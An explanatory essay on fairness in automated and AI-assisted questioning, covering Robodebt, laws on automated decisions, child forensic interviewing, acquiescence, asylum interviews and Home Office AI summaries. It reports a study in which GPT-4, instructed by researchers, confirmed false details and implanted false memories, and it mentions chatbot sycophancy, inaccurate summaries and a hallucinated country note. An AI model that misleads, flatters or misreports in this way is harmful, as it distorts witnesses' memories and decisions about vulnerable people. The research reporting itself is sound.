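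Australia's Robodebt scheme also relied on averaging and on people's failure to reply, but on a larger scale. From 2016, the government compared the income that people on benefits had reported every two weeks with annual figures from the tax office, and sent letters asking them to confirm or correct their income online. If they didn't reply, the system spread the annual figure evenly over the periods of employment on record and calculated a debt. It could do the same to people who replied, if they confirmed the annual total, which was often correct, and gave no further detail. Deanna Amato learned of her debt when the government took her tax refund. In 2019, the government conceded in her court case that it could not base the debt on averaging alone. It eventually agreed to repay or cancel debts for more than 400,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the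 scheme "neither fair nor legal".

### What laws on automated decisions require

Several newer laws give people rights when a computer makes or shapes an important decision about them. Most require some kind of notice before the decision but give people a chance to respond only after it.

| Law | Before the decision | After the decision | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 and related articles | Notice of automated decision-making | In many cases, a human review and a chance to give one's view and contest the result | May 2018 |
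| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Notice of automated decision-making | Information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human review and a way to contest the result | February 2026 for these rules |
| EU AI Act | Notice that a high-risk system is in use | An explanation on request | Originally August 2026; EU legislators moved to delay this to December 2027 |
| Colorado's AI Act of 2024 | Notice and a description of the system | Reasons for a refusal, correction of wrong data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible | Postponed to June 2026; lawmakers then moved to replace it with a narrower law from January 2027 |
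| California's privacy regulations on automated decisions | Notice and, with exceptions, a right to opt out | Information about how the system reached the result | January 2027 for existing uses |

The dates for the EU AI Act and Colorado have already shifted, so anyone relying on either law should check the version in force.

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits organisations from making decisions with legal or similarly serious effects solely by automated means, unless a contract makes that necessary, the person has explicitly consented or a law authorises it. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision, but Article 22 doesn't require the organisation to hear their view before deciding. A law that authorises the automation, as would be common for public benefits, must contain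 "suitable measures" to protect people, but Article 22 doesn't list them.

Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. Employees' names appeared throughout Davison's case, so a government could argue that the article did not apply. The EU Court of Justice has limited this argument. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, it held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Under the UK Act, the test is whether a human was meaningfully involved. An examiner who only applied a logic tree that treated silence as fraud would probably fail that test, though this will remain uncertain until courts have considered similar cases.

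The UK Act lifts the general prohibition and permits automated decisions, subject to the safeguards in the table. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that use health information and other sensitive data, so an automated disability assessment would face more restrictions than an automated check of someone's wages.

The EU AI Act covers systems that assist a human as well as those that decide alone, and its list of high-risk uses includes access to public benefits. Someone in Bauserman's position could get an explanation of the AI's role and the main reasons for the decision, but the Act would not give him a right to a hearing or oblige the agency to read his reply.

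Colorado's 2024 law comes closer to addressing Bauserman's problem, because it lets a person who has been refused correct the data behind the refusal. That works well when a date is wrong or a wage belongs to somebody else, but less well when the data is accurate but has been misinterpreted. Bauserman's employer had paid him that sum, and he needed to explain what it was for. The human appeal would have been more useful to him than the right to correct data.

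California's regulations apply to businesses above certain thresholds, not to state agencies, so they would not cover a system like MiDAS. They cover decisions that businesses make about jobs, housing, credit, education and health care. A business can avoid offering an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who has the power to overturn the decision. The reviewer must consider the information a person sends in, but this happens only after the business has refused them.

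None of these laws settles what an organisation may conclude when someone doesn't answer. An agency could post a notice to the person's online account, wait ten days, treat silence as an admission and offer a human review afterwards. Other law would determine whether that was fair.

Some of that other law is older and stricter. The right to be heard before an authority takes a measure against someone is a general principle of EU law, and it also binds national authorities when they apply that law. In September 2015, the US Department of Labor told Michigan that an automated system could not make findings of unemployment fraud, and that every finding needed a complete investigation and a chance for the person to rebut the allegations first. Michigan's questionnaire gave online claimants ten days to respond, while federal law requires a state to give people at least 60 days to present evidence,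 and to consider what they send, before it takes their federal tax refund for an unemployment debt.

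## Leading questions: children, adults with intellectual disabilities, and witnesses questioned by AI

Most adults who notice an accusation built into a question, like the one in Michigan's fraud questionnaire, can reject it. Young children and some adults with intellectual disabilities find this much harder, and officials may use their answers to decide where a child will live or whether somebody goes to prison. Researchers have therefore closely studied how the type of question affects their answers.

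### Recall and recognition

An open prompt such as "Tell me what happened" requires a person to search their own memory, while "Did he hit you?" only requires them to recognise, or seem to recognise, something the interviewer has suggested. *A structured forensic interview protocol improves the quality and informativeness of investigative interviews* (Lamb, Orbach and colleagues, 2007) gives this as the probable reason why children in many laboratory studies answered open prompts more accurately. A child who has forgotten can still say yes, and the interviewer can't tell that yes from one based on memory. Yes/no questions are riskiest with children aged six and under.

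In real abuse cases, researchers seldom know what happened, so they can rarely check directly whether an account is accurate. Brown, Lamb and colleagues (2013), in *The NICHD Investigative Interview Protocol*, avoided this problem by staging an event for 128 children aged five to seven. Each child dressed up as a pirate at school and posed for photographs, and a stranger came in and argued briefly with the photographer. Interviewers asked the children about it four to six weeks later. When they used general invitations ("Tell me everything you remember"), 87% to 89% of what the children said was correct, depending on the order of the interview. For questions with words like "what" or "when", the figure was 75% to 85%.

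The interviewers asked no yes/no questions in this part of the interview, so the study doesn't show how accurately the children would have answered them. Answers to suggestive questions were about 80% correct, which is surprisingly high, but the researchers defined "suggestive" broadly. A question about the colour of the sword counted as suggestive if the child hadn't mentioned a sword, even though the costume included one. A question about a sword that never existed would be a harder test.

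Open prompts tend to leave gaps. In the largest group of children, "what" and "when" questions brought out an average of 9.2 correct minor details, such as colours, while general invitations brought out 3.8. But only 76% of the minor details from "what" and "when" questions were correct, compared with 91% from invitations. Which details are minor also depends on the decision. The date the brother started sleeping on the sofa adds little to the story, but it could settle the housing claim.

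An open-ended prompt can also suggest an answer. The interviewers said they had heard about a class trip to a fire station and asked the children to describe it. The trip had never happened, but 14 of the 128 children (11%) said it had and gave details.

### The NICHD protocol

Lamb and colleagues developed the NICHD protocol at the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development because ordinary training had failed. Interviewers in several countries knew they should use open prompts and often believed they were doing so, but studies of their interviews showed that they rarely did. The protocol gives them sample wording and an order to follow.

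The interviewer begins by explaining who they are and setting ground rules. The child should talk only about things that really happened, and can say "I don't know" or "I don't understand," or correct the interviewer. These rules are meant to counter acquiescence. Many children assume that an adult who asks a question expects an answer and already knows it.

Next, the interviewer puts the child at ease and asks for a practice narrative, a detailed account of something recent and neutral, such as that morning. The child learns how much detail the interviewer wants and gets used to doing most of the talking. The type of practice seems to matter. In the pirate study, some children practised with "what" and yes/no questions instead. When the interviewer then asked these children about the fire station before the real event, 70% of what they said about the real event was correct, compared with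 88% when the real event came first. The other groups showed no clear effect of order.

The interviewer then raises the subject of the investigation as openly as possible and becomes more specific only if the child doesn't identify it. Once the child makes an allegation, the interviewer says "Tell me everything" and lets the child finish. The interviewer then asks whether it happened once or more than once, and follows up with cued invitations, which use the child's own words to ask for more. Cues about actions work best at every age. Cues about periods of time, such as asking what happened between two events, start to help only at about age eight.

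Specific questions come after that, and yes/no questions come last, to fill essential gaps. In Brown and colleagues' study, interviewers who had asked a specific question went back to an open prompt such as "Tell me more about that". The interview ends on a neutral topic.

The same types of question would look like this in an interview about the housing claim:

| Type of question | With a child | With the housing applicant (invented) |
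|---|---|---|
| Invitation | "Tell me everything that happened." | "Tell me who has been sleeping at your home." |
| Cued invitation | "You mentioned a car. Tell me more about that." | "You mentioned your brother. Tell me more about him staying with you." |
| Directive question, about something already mentioned | "When did that happen?" | "When did he arrive?" |
| Option-posing question, such as yes/no | "Did he hit you?" | "Does he pay you rent?" |
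| Suggestive question | "He hit you, didn't he?" | "So he's living with you now?" |

Much of the protocol's opening is scripted, the types of question come in a set order, and the interviewer improvises mainly by reusing what the child has said. The results therefore support a structured interview made up largely of open prompts, but provide little evidence about a chatbot that simply talks to people in a friendly way.

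The protocol is also compatible with conversational interviewing. It stops interviewers from suggesting what happened, while Schober and Conrad's interviewers explained what words meant. An AI can explain words without suggesting what happened if it asks for the facts before it explains the rule.

### What changed in real interviews

Studies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and Canada compared interviews that used the protocol with interviews about similar incidents that did not. Interviewers using the protocol gave at least three times as many open prompts and about half as many option-posing and suggestive ones. According to Lamb and colleagues, about half of the relevant details and more than 80% of preschoolers' first disclosures of sexual abuse came in response to open prompts. Many practitioners had thought four- to six-year-olds were too young for this kind of interview.

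In Brown and colleagues' comparison of the four countries, invitations still made up only 30% to 48% of interviewers' prompts. Directive questions, which are also fairly open, brought the total to between 68% and 76%, and the rest were option-posing or suggestive. *Children’s Elaboration of Forensically Relevant Information in Response to Invitations*, a study of 256 interviews with preschoolers, cites earlier findings that interviewers typically give one invitation and then switch to another type of question. A child who says little at first may therefore not get another chance to answer in their own words.

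Interviewers also slip back into old habits. Lamb and colleagues describe a comparison of four training programmes in which interviewers clearly improved only if they used the full protocol and kept attending regular workshops. Those who took only an intensive initial course did little better than before. In another study, interviewers who had been getting feedback on every interview used fewer open prompts in the six months after it stopped, and moved to narrower questions earlier in the interview.

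Later assessments are favourable. *International perspective on guidelines and policies for child custody and child maltreatment* describes the protocol as having the strongest research base of the methods it covers. CrimeSolutions' *NICHD Investigative Interview Protocol*, a US Justice Department review, rates it "Promising" because prosecutors were more likely to file charges in cases that used it. The increase in charges suggests that the children's accounts were more useful to prosecutors, but it doesn't prove that they were more accurate.

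The original protocol did little for children who didn't want to talk. Lamb and colleagues report that more than a third of suspected victims disclosed no abuse in formal interviews, including some in cases with clear evidence of it. In a revised version, the interviewer therefore builds rapport before explaining the ground rules and offers encouragement and emotional support throughout. The agency that interviews children across Israel adopted this version, and the Nuffield Foundation's *Timely disclosures mean timely interventions* (2019) reports that interviewers there became more supportive over the course of training and children more cooperative. *Assessing the Individual Interviewer Rapport-Building and Supportive Techniques of the R-NICHD Protocol* cites several studies in which the revised version did better than the original, including on disclosure.

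However, the interviewer's support has to be independent of the child's answers. "You're doing well, take your time" is harmless whatever the child says next, but a child who hears "well done" straight after making an allegation learns which answers the interviewer likes.

### Acquiescence in adults with intellectual disabilities

Researchers have long worried that people with intellectual disabilities tend to say yes to questions. Sigelman and colleagues summed up this pattern in the title of their 1981 paper, "When in doubt say yes". They tested it with pairs of questions that had opposite meanings, like the nurse's two questions about the stairs.

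A reputation for acquiescence can do serious harm. Yi (2025), in *Narrative Practice in Investigative Interviews of Individuals With Intellectual Disability*, notes that people with intellectual disabilities are at higher risk of sexual assault, but that investigators often see them as unreliable and their cases are less likely to progress through the legal system.

Finlay and Lyons have argued that the questions cause much of the problem. Their *Methodological issues in interviewing and using self-report questionnaires* (2001) reviews difficult kinds of question, including those that ask people to judge quantities or make generalisations. In a 2002 article, they proposed that people often say yes because the grammar or the judgment is too hard for them, and less often out of submissiveness. Consistent with this, the research reviewed in *A person-centered approach to home and community-based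 services outcome measurement* found that people are more likely to give biased answers to harder questions. Negative wording, frequency, time and abstract ideas all cause difficulty. A disability form that asks "In the past six months, how often have you been unable to prepare a meal?" combines the first three.

Rapley and Antaki went further, arguing that what looks like a person's trait can be a product of the interview, which makes "acquiescence" a misleading label. *Questioning the answer* describes their detailed analysis of interactions with people with intellectual disabilities, including conversations during formal tests. Someone who says no and then hears the same question again, for instance, may reasonably conclude that no was wrong. Yes can also be a true answer to two opposite questions, because a man may manage the stairs alone in the morning and need help by the evening.

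Acquiescence probably comes from both the person and the questions, but an agency can change only the questions. An agency that treated acquiescence as purely a personal trait might screen applicants for it and ignore the answers of those who failed. If the questions caused much of that acquiescence, the agency would be penalising applicants for its own wording.

Yi tested whether open questions help. In South Korea, 48 adults with intellectual disabilities put on a cowboy costume for a photographer and, two or three hours later, answered seven open, seven specific and seven misleading questions about it. The open questions drew an average of 35 accurate details and 5 inaccurate ones, while the specific questions drew 18 accurate and 10 inaccurate. Nearly 90% of the details given in response to open questions were accurate, compared with about two-thirds for specific questions. Misleading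 questions produced more than twice as many inaccurate details as open ones.

Practising with open questions also helped. Before the main interview, interviewers asked half the groups open questions about the previous weekend and the other half specific ones. Adults who had practised with open questions later gave an average of 27 accurate details, compared with 17 for the others. The two sets of adults gave about the same number of inaccurate details.

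These results leave out the people for whom open questions worked worst. Yi excluded adults who said little or nothing during the practice, which removed five of the 26 people in the group with open questions and one of the 28 in the other. In interviews from around the time of Sigelman's work, people with intellectual disabilities also answered yes/no questions and picture choices more often than open questions. Yi cites research suggesting that focused questions may work better for people with moderate disabilities, and Brown and colleagues cite similar findings for children of three and four. An AI that used only open prompts would get good accounts from many people but almost nothing from some of those who most need help.

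### Making questions easier, and what can go wrong

For someone who struggles with open prompts, the interviewer can replace a yes/no question with a choice, such as "Do you cook for yourself, or does somebody cook for you?" The person then can't just answer yes to everything. But they may pick whichever option came last (recency bias), and many people find either/or questions harder than yes/no ones. The interviewer could ask again later with the order reversed, after explaining that repeating the question doesn't mean the first answer was wrong.

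Pictures reduce the need for words and memory. A woman who can't describe her mornings may be able to sort cards showing washing, dressing and making breakfast into things she does alone and things she does with help. Yi suggests picture cards or line drawings for people with limited speech. But pictures restrict people to situations that somebody thought to draw, and a picture of a specific act can be as suggestive as a question about it. Lamb and colleagues warn that drawings and anatomical dolls can make children's accounts less accurate.

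An interviewer can also repeat an answer in simpler words and ask whether it is right. This catches some misunderstandings, but it is another yes/no question, so the people most likely to agree with a wrong suggestion are also most likely to approve a wrong summary. Even ordinary adults sometimes approve a chatbot's inaccurate summary of what they said. It may help to have the person practise correcting the interviewer early on, for instance by deliberately getting their favourite food wrong and praising them for objecting. Asking "What did I get wrong?" is also safer than asking "Is that right?", though it too can pressure someone to find a mistake.

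A supporter who knows the person can explain a question, notice distress and recognise an answer that doesn't fit the person's life, but can also answer in their place. In *Experiences of participation in people with intellectual disability*, professionals suspected that other people had helped with the answers to a survey, and worried that staff, managers or fellow residents had manipulated some respondents. One also said that relatives and staff believed they knew the person's best interests. The danger is greater when the supporter has a stake in the decision, as a care home does if it loses money when a resident moves out. An AI that receives typed answers can't tell who is typing. The agency could let the person answer some questions alone and record which answers came from the supporter.

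All of these methods take time, and Yi recommends giving people longer to answer. This is one of the easier changes for an AI to make, because other people don't have to wait while it questions someone, but a session that times out after five minutes would remove the benefit.

### An AI that confirms false details

Adults without disabilities are suggestible too. In the 1970s, Loftus and Palmer showed people a film of a car accident and found that their estimates of the cars' speed depended on whether the question said the cars "hit" each other or used a stronger or weaker verb. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, including Loftus, tested what happens when an AI asks misleading questions.

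Two hundred people watched a silent security video of an armed robbery, two and a half minutes long, and were then assigned at random to four groups of 50. The first group got no questioning at this stage. The second filled in a survey of 25 yes/no questions, five of which contained a false detail. For example, one was about a security camera "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. The third group got the same questions from a scripted chatbot that didn't react to the answers.

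In the last group, the chatbot used GPT-4 to comment on each answer. The researchers had instructed it to confirm the false details and to tell people who rejected one that their answer didn't fit the evidence. None of the robbers had a tattoo, but when one participant wasn't sure that any did, the chatbot replied that this didn't match its records, but that a tattoo might have been easy to miss. The participant later reported seeing a tattoo.

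After a short game, everyone answered questions about the video, and 194 answered them again a week later. The table shows the average share of the five false details that people remembered as real.

| Questioning after the video | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 with feedback | 36.4% | 36.8% |

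Misleading questions did harm even without AI. The rate among people who took the survey was twice the rate among people who were not questioned. The difference between the survey and the scripted chatbot could easily be due to chance. Feedback from GPT-4 raised the rate significantly above both.

A week later, the figure for GPT-4 had hardly changed, but the figure for the group with no questioning had risen almost to the survey group's initial level. Chan and colleagues suggest that these people confused the video with things they had imagined or heard about since. The memory test may also have contributed, because they took it twice and it asked about a tattoo, among other things. If so, even a neutral check of somebody's memory can introduce a false detail.

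Chan and colleagues also report that people were about twice as confident in their false memories after talking to GPT-4 as they were without questioning. This difference may partly reflect more false memories rather than greater certainty about each one. Every false memory scored at least 1 on a scale up to 3, but the average without questioning was 0.48, so the average must include zeros for people who had no false memory.

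This is an early result with a model that is now old, and the researchers deliberately made it mislead people. It shows what confirming feedback can do to memory, but doesn't measure how often an AI would give such feedback without being told to. That could happen in at least two ways. Chatbots tend to agree with their users (sycophancy), so one might praise a mistaken answer. An AI could also trust a wrong record. If MiDAS had been able to talk, it might have told claimants that their reports of no income were "not in line with the evidence", when the evidence was only an averaged wage. Some of them might have started to doubt their own memory of when they had worked.

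An interviewer sometimes has to tell people about a conflicting record. Bauserman's claim went wrong partly because nobody mentioned his bonus. The AI could first ask for the person's own account and save it, and only then say what the record shows and that it may be wrong. The file would then contain an answer given before the AI mentioned the record.

### Language models as interviewers of children

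An AI interviewer doesn't get tired or need refresher workshops, so it might seem well suited to a protocol that people find hard to follow. *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports an early test in which ChatGPT-3.5 interviewed 40 children aged six to eight about a short video of a man and a child playing a game. An assistant typed in each child's answer and read the model's next question aloud. Untrained university students interviewed 38 other children. The model and the students got the same instructions, which included always trying to use open questions.

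Neither did so. Of the model's 435 questions, 63% were closed and only one was open. The students did only slightly better, with 58% closed and 3% open. Most of their other acceptable questions were "what" or "how" questions. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model was competent at following best practice, but their counts don't support this.

The model was more efficient, asking about 11 questions per child compared with 23 for the students, who more often repeated themselves or strayed from the subject. It obtained about as many distinct correct details, 8.5 on average against 7.5, though in both groups the children reported only about a tenth of what was in the video. The students drew out more false details in total, but the number per question did not differ significantly.

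The study also gives only weak support to the usual advice on questions. The recommended types drew more correct details than the others (1.58 per question against 0.97) but also more incorrect ones (0.18 against 0.12), so the share of errors was about the same. Because nearly all the recommended questions were "what" or "how" questions, the study doesn't show how well invitations would have worked.

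ChatGPT-3.5 is far behind current models, so a new test could turn out very differently. The instructions also told the model to use open questions without giving it the NICHD protocol, and human interviewers who get only general advice fail in much the same way. Researchers have also used language models to play the child so that human interviewers can practise. Practice with simulated children improves questioning on average, but in one study that Sun and colleagues cite, only 32% to 43% of trainees showed a reliable improvement.

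Sun and colleagues suggest using a model to propose the next question to a human interviewer. A model could also check questions, its own or a human's, before they are asked. It would compare each question with what the interviewee has said so far and flag any person, object or event they haven't mentioned. It would have flagged the question about the robber's tattoo, for example. None of these studies tested such a check, and some flagged questions would still be necessary, such as asking an applicant whether anyone else sleeps in her home.

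## Asylum interviews: trauma, translation and changing accounts

Asylum officials, like people who interview children about abuse, have to judge accounts they usually can't check. Applicants may have to tell their story several times over months or years, often through an interpreter. Officials often take differences between these accounts as a sign of lying.

### From interview to decision

*Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), which the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group commissioned from lawyers, describes the UK process. An applicant first has a screening interview, where officials take biometric information and ask for documents. The main interview comes later, in person or by video, in a language the applicant should be able to understand. Staff usually record and transcribe it, and the transcript can run to more than 50 pages. A decision-maker,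 who may never have met the applicant, then decides the claim in writing. People whose claims fail can usually appeal to a tribunal.

The decision-maker first considers whether the applicant probably has a characteristic that could lead to persecution, such as a religion or political opinion, and really fears being persecuted for it. If so, the decision-maker must judge whether there is a reasonable likelihood that the applicant would be persecuted on return and left without protection. Someone who has fled torture rarely has documents to prove it, so much depends on whether the decision-maker believes the account.

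*Untested assumptions* describes a 2005 study of Swedish Migration Board staff, whose most common rule of thumb was to look for contradictions between accounts given on different occasions. Under UK guidelines in force around 2002, discrepancies and new claims of mistreatment could also affect an applicant's credibility.

### Refugees with no reason to lie

The rule of thumb works only if honest people tell much the same story each time. *Discrepancies in autobiographical memories* (Herlihy, Scragg and Turner, 2002) tested this with 27 Kosovan and 12 Bosnian refugees in England. The UK had let them stay as members of groups under a UN programme, so none had needed to tell their story to get asylum, and nothing depended on what they told the researchers.

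Herlihy interviewed each person twice through an interpreter, three to 32 weeks apart. Each person described one traumatic event and one non-traumatic event, and answered set questions about each, such as when it happened. They rated each detail as central or peripheral to their experience. The researchers divided the number of details that differed in the second interview, including new ones, by the number of details in the first.

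All 39 people's accounts differed between the two interviews. The average discrepancy rate was 0.32, so someone who gave 100 details in the first interview would typically change or add about 32 in the second. The rate was significantly higher for peripheral details than for central ones, though this difference was less clear among the Kosovans alone.

The rate of discrepancies rose with the time between interviews among people with severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress (a correlation of 0.70), but there was no such link among those with milder symptoms. If this holds more widely, traumatised applicants look less credible the longer an authority makes them wait between interviews. But Herlihy and colleagues had not predicted the result and warn that it could be due to chance. The Bosnians also waited 159 days on average and the Kosovans 29, so the effect of delay is hard to separate from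 other differences between the two groups.

One man said of the military police in his first interview, "we were slapped around", and in his second, "we were badly beaten". His mood may have been different, though an official might call the change exaggeration. Other people had lived through many similar events and may have described a different one the second time, or mixed up two of them. Some probably remembered more because the first interview had started them thinking.

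The study shows that a contradiction alone is not enough to conclude that someone is lying. If every honest person's account changes, only the number or kind of changes could help an official tell who is lying. The study included no liars, so it can't show whether they contradict themselves more often than honest people do.

### Late disclosures and missing dates

Applicants often leave out the worst of what happened to them. *Refugee blues* summarises a study by Bögner, Herlihy and Brewin of people's experiences in Home Office interviews. Those with a history of sexual violence reported more difficulty disclosing personal information and were more likely to dissociate, or feel cut off from what is happening. They also had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress and more shame. A woman may have to tell a male officer, through a male interpreter, that she was raped. Herlihy points out that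 men have to disclose rape too.

Shame or mistrust can keep asylum seekers silent about traumatic events even when speaking would help them. A rape first mentioned at appeal may therefore be true, even if it looks like an invention to rescue a failing claim. In *The texture of narrative dilemmas*, UK professionals described people who revealed traumatic events only after they had permission to stay, when the disclosure could no longer help them win it. These recollections don't show how common such late disclosures are.

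Applicants may also give inconsistent dates. *Associations between memory loss and trauma in US asylum seekers* reviews reports that clinicians wrote for asylum cases. One report describes a 75-year-old woman from the Democratic Republic of Congo who spoke of her traumatic experiences almost as one continuous event lasting a few months. Her written statement had placed them in separate episodes over several years. An official who compared the two accounts would find contradictions in nearly every date.

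Some people also remember events only in general terms. They may recall that soldiers used to come at night but be unable to describe any particular night. *Untested assumptions* cites a study that found more of this "overgeneral" memory in asylum seekers with post-traumatic stress disorder and depression. A vague account is therefore weak evidence of lying. Pressing for a date can create inconsistencies, because someone who guesses to satisfy the interviewer may well guess differently next time.

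### Through an interpreter or a machine

Interpretation can change the meaning of a question or an answer. In a hypothetical case, an officer asks a man whether he was ever detained, and the interpreter uses a word that means "imprisoned". Police once held the man overnight at a station, but he has never been in prison, so he says no. The English transcript records that he denied being detained. At his appeal, a different interpreter uses a broader word, and he describes the night at the station. He told the truth both times, but the tribunal now has two conflicting answers.

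Changes of interpreter are common. Shehadeh (2026) interviewed people with experience of interpreting in UK asylum cases and describes how the Home Office hires a main contractor, which uses an agency to find the interpreter. The applicant has no say in the choice. One practitioner said that this chain determines who ends up marked as inconsistent.

Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023) reports that a judge in the United States rejected a Pashto-speaking refugee's claim because her written statement did not match her interviews. She had said in the interviews that she went through an event alone, but the statement seemed to mention other people. Uma Mirkhail, a translator, later found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we".

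The Star's *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases* (2023) describes translation tools that turned names into months of the year and got time frames wrong. Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions* describes a survivor of domestic violence who reported abuse by "mi jefe". The phrase literally means "my boss" but is also commonly used to mean "my father", so a literal translation would wrongly place the abuse at work instead of at home.

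Most of these examples come from one organisation, which provides human translators, and involve old tools. They show how a mistranslation can ruin a claim, but not how often this happens. Newer systems probably make fewer such mistakes, though quality still depends heavily on the language. *MaTIAS* (De Wilde, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) tested machine translation for sending notices to residents of Belgian reception centres and found the Tigrinya translations too poor to use.

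Readers are also bad at noticing this kind of error, because a sentence with "we" in place of "I" still reads fluently. Research cited in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) found that clumsy wording reduces people's trust in a translation more than wrong meaning does.

### The Home Office's summaries

The UK Home Office, the interior ministry, uses language models after asylum interviews. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool summarises the interview transcript for the decision-maker, and its Asylum Policy Search tool finds and summarises information about the applicant's country. According to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, both run on OpenAI's GPT-4o. All asylum decision-makers have had the search tool since July 2025 and the summaries since April 2026.

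The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) found that decision-makers with AI summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than a comparison group, a saving of 32%. A search tool, also piloted, saved 37 minutes per case. Of the 26 users who answered a survey about the summaries, 77% said the summaries helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought they contained the right amount of information.

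Specialists checked every summary before anyone used it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office then compared a sample of decisions and found no effect on their quality. But because the known faulty summaries were gone, the pilot couldn't show what happens when a decision-maker receives one.

Specialists no longer review most summaries. Between April and July 2026, they reviewed 203, about 0.3% of the total by Open Rights Group's estimate. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 22% of those failed. If the specialists picked the summaries at random, the true failure rate is probably between 17% and 28%, well above the pilot's 9%.

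The two rates may not measure the same thing, though. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the department's explanation of its marking form. A summary fails if it doesn't help a reader understand the case or if it scores badly for consistency. Reviewers also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a bad score on this can't make it fail. The 22% may therefore miss some of the errors that matter most to applicants.

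The Home Office's main defence is that people still make the decisions. Norris (2026), then the responsible minister, told Parliament in a written answer, *Asylum*, that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. The legal opinion expresses doubt that this is compatible with the time savings, because someone who checked each summary against the whole transcript would save little time. A summary could still make a full reading faster, and some users described it as a refresher. But the pilot summaries had no references to the transcript, so a reader who doubted a sentence had to search for its source.

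Applicants can correct the transcript, but according to Illingworth they never see the summary, and the Home Office doesn't tell them it has used AI on their case. The legal opinion suggests showing them the AI's output before the decision, so they or their advisers can point out mistakes. Open Rights Group says denying them this chance may breach data protection law, and wants the Home Office to suspend both tools. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (October 2026) said the borders inspector was considering an investigation. OpenAI has said it will retire GPT-4 in January 2027. A newer model may well write better summaries, but the Home Office would have to repeat its tests to find out.

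Invented country information is another risk. The Home Office refused asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child, citing an official note that said they could return safely. According to *Une Marocaine demande l'asile, Londres lui oppose un rapport fantôme* (2026), a judge found that the note had probably never existed. Bot Mutiny adds that the judge called it "AI hallucinated", though it isn't clear whether either of the Home Office's tools produced it. A lawyer can look for a document that a refusal cites, but not for a fact missing from a summary that the applicant never sees.

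### What disappears from a summary

A summary can also mislead without containing an obvious error. The table continues the invented case of the man whom police held overnight.

| In the interview | In a plausible summary | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Asked whether he was ever detained, he says, "No, not in prison" | He was never detained | The qualification, which suggests that something else happened |
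| Asked when he left the country, he pauses for a long time and says, "Maybe March" | He left in March | The hesitation and the "maybe" |
| Asked whether anybody helped him, he mentions a cousin for the first time | He later added that a cousin had helped him | The question, without which the cousin looks like an afterthought |

An asylum applicant may pause and say he left in "maybe March", only for the interview summary to record "March". If he says at his appeal that he left in April, a decision-maker who has read only the summary will see two firm dates that conflict. Anyone who read "maybe March" would know he had never been sure. A typed transcript may omit the pause, but it can still be heard on the recording.

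The legal opinion cites research from 2024 in which language models struggled with ambiguity and implied meaning, and neglected the middle of long texts. Current models may do better, but any summary has to leave things out. Choosing what to keep requires predicting which details will matter later, and an applicant's "maybe" about a date often matters only once a different date appears.

### When a contradiction should count

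Some asylum claims are false, so officials can't ignore contradictions. Herlihy, Jobson and Turner (2012), in *Just Tell Us What Happened to You*, acknowledge that people can be motivated to lie about traumatic experiences in order to enter a country. Officials also have good reason to ask about small details. Anybody who follows the news could describe the outline of a demonstration that the police broke up, but somebody who was there is more likely to know what was lying in the street. However, these are also the details that honest people change most, and a well-rehearsed lie may be more consistent than a true account. An official could therefore treat a rich account as some support for a claim, while giving little weight to changes in its peripheral details.

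A contradiction is more informative if it concerns something central that the person could hardly confuse, such as whether a brother is alive. It is also more informative if the person was asked the same clear question both times and the translation was reliable. Other people's evidence can help. *AA v SOSHD* (Lee, 2026) describes an appeal in which a witness's letter called the appellant a distinguished member of the Muslim Brotherhood. The objection was that this evidence went beyond what the appellant had said about his own involvement.

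To test an account fairly, officials should collect it with care. They should begin with open prompts, offer a choice of male or female interviewer and interpreter, and try to keep the same interpreter throughout. *Assessing asylum seekers, refugees and undocumented migrants*, a guide for clinicians, recommends breaks and frequent checks of understanding, and notes that one session is often too short for a full account.

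The official should then compare the original questions and answers before calling anything a contradiction. In the invented case, a second interpreter could listen to the recording and hear that the man had denied only that he had been in prison. If a conflict remains and could affect the decision, the official should ask the person about it before relying on it. The clinicians' guide gives similar advice for when a patient's account seems inconsistent. According to the legal opinion, UK public law requires authorities to take reasonable steps to get the relevant information and, in some circumstances, to hear the person affected.

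The official might raise the discrepancy by saying, "In your first interview, you said no when we asked whether you had been detained. Today you told us about a night at a police station. Can you help us understand this?" The man needs to hear both questions and both answers in his own language, and to have time to think. The official shouldn't suggest an explanation, such as a mistake by the interpreter, because a liar could accept it, and so could an honest person who no longer remembers why the answers differed.

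In *AA v SOSHD*, a witness first said that someone had helped him write a letter and that his daughter had translated it. But the letter ended with an offer to adapt it to "a formal affidavit format", which looked like leftover chatbot text. When the judge asked about this, the witness said he had written the letter himself in Arabic, had ChatGPT translate it, and asked his daughter to compare the two versions. Nobody then argued that the evidence deserved less weight because of the AI translation. If the judge had relied on that sentence in the ruling without asking about it, the witness could not have explained it.

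Asking a person to explain a contradiction doesn't settle every case, because liars can invent explanations, but some explanations can be checked against a recording or a document. It also takes time, because a decision-maker who didn't conduct the interview may notice the contradiction only weeks later and have to defer the decision for a short second conversation. Deferring the decision is still likely to be quicker than an appeal, and the person's memory will have had less time to change.

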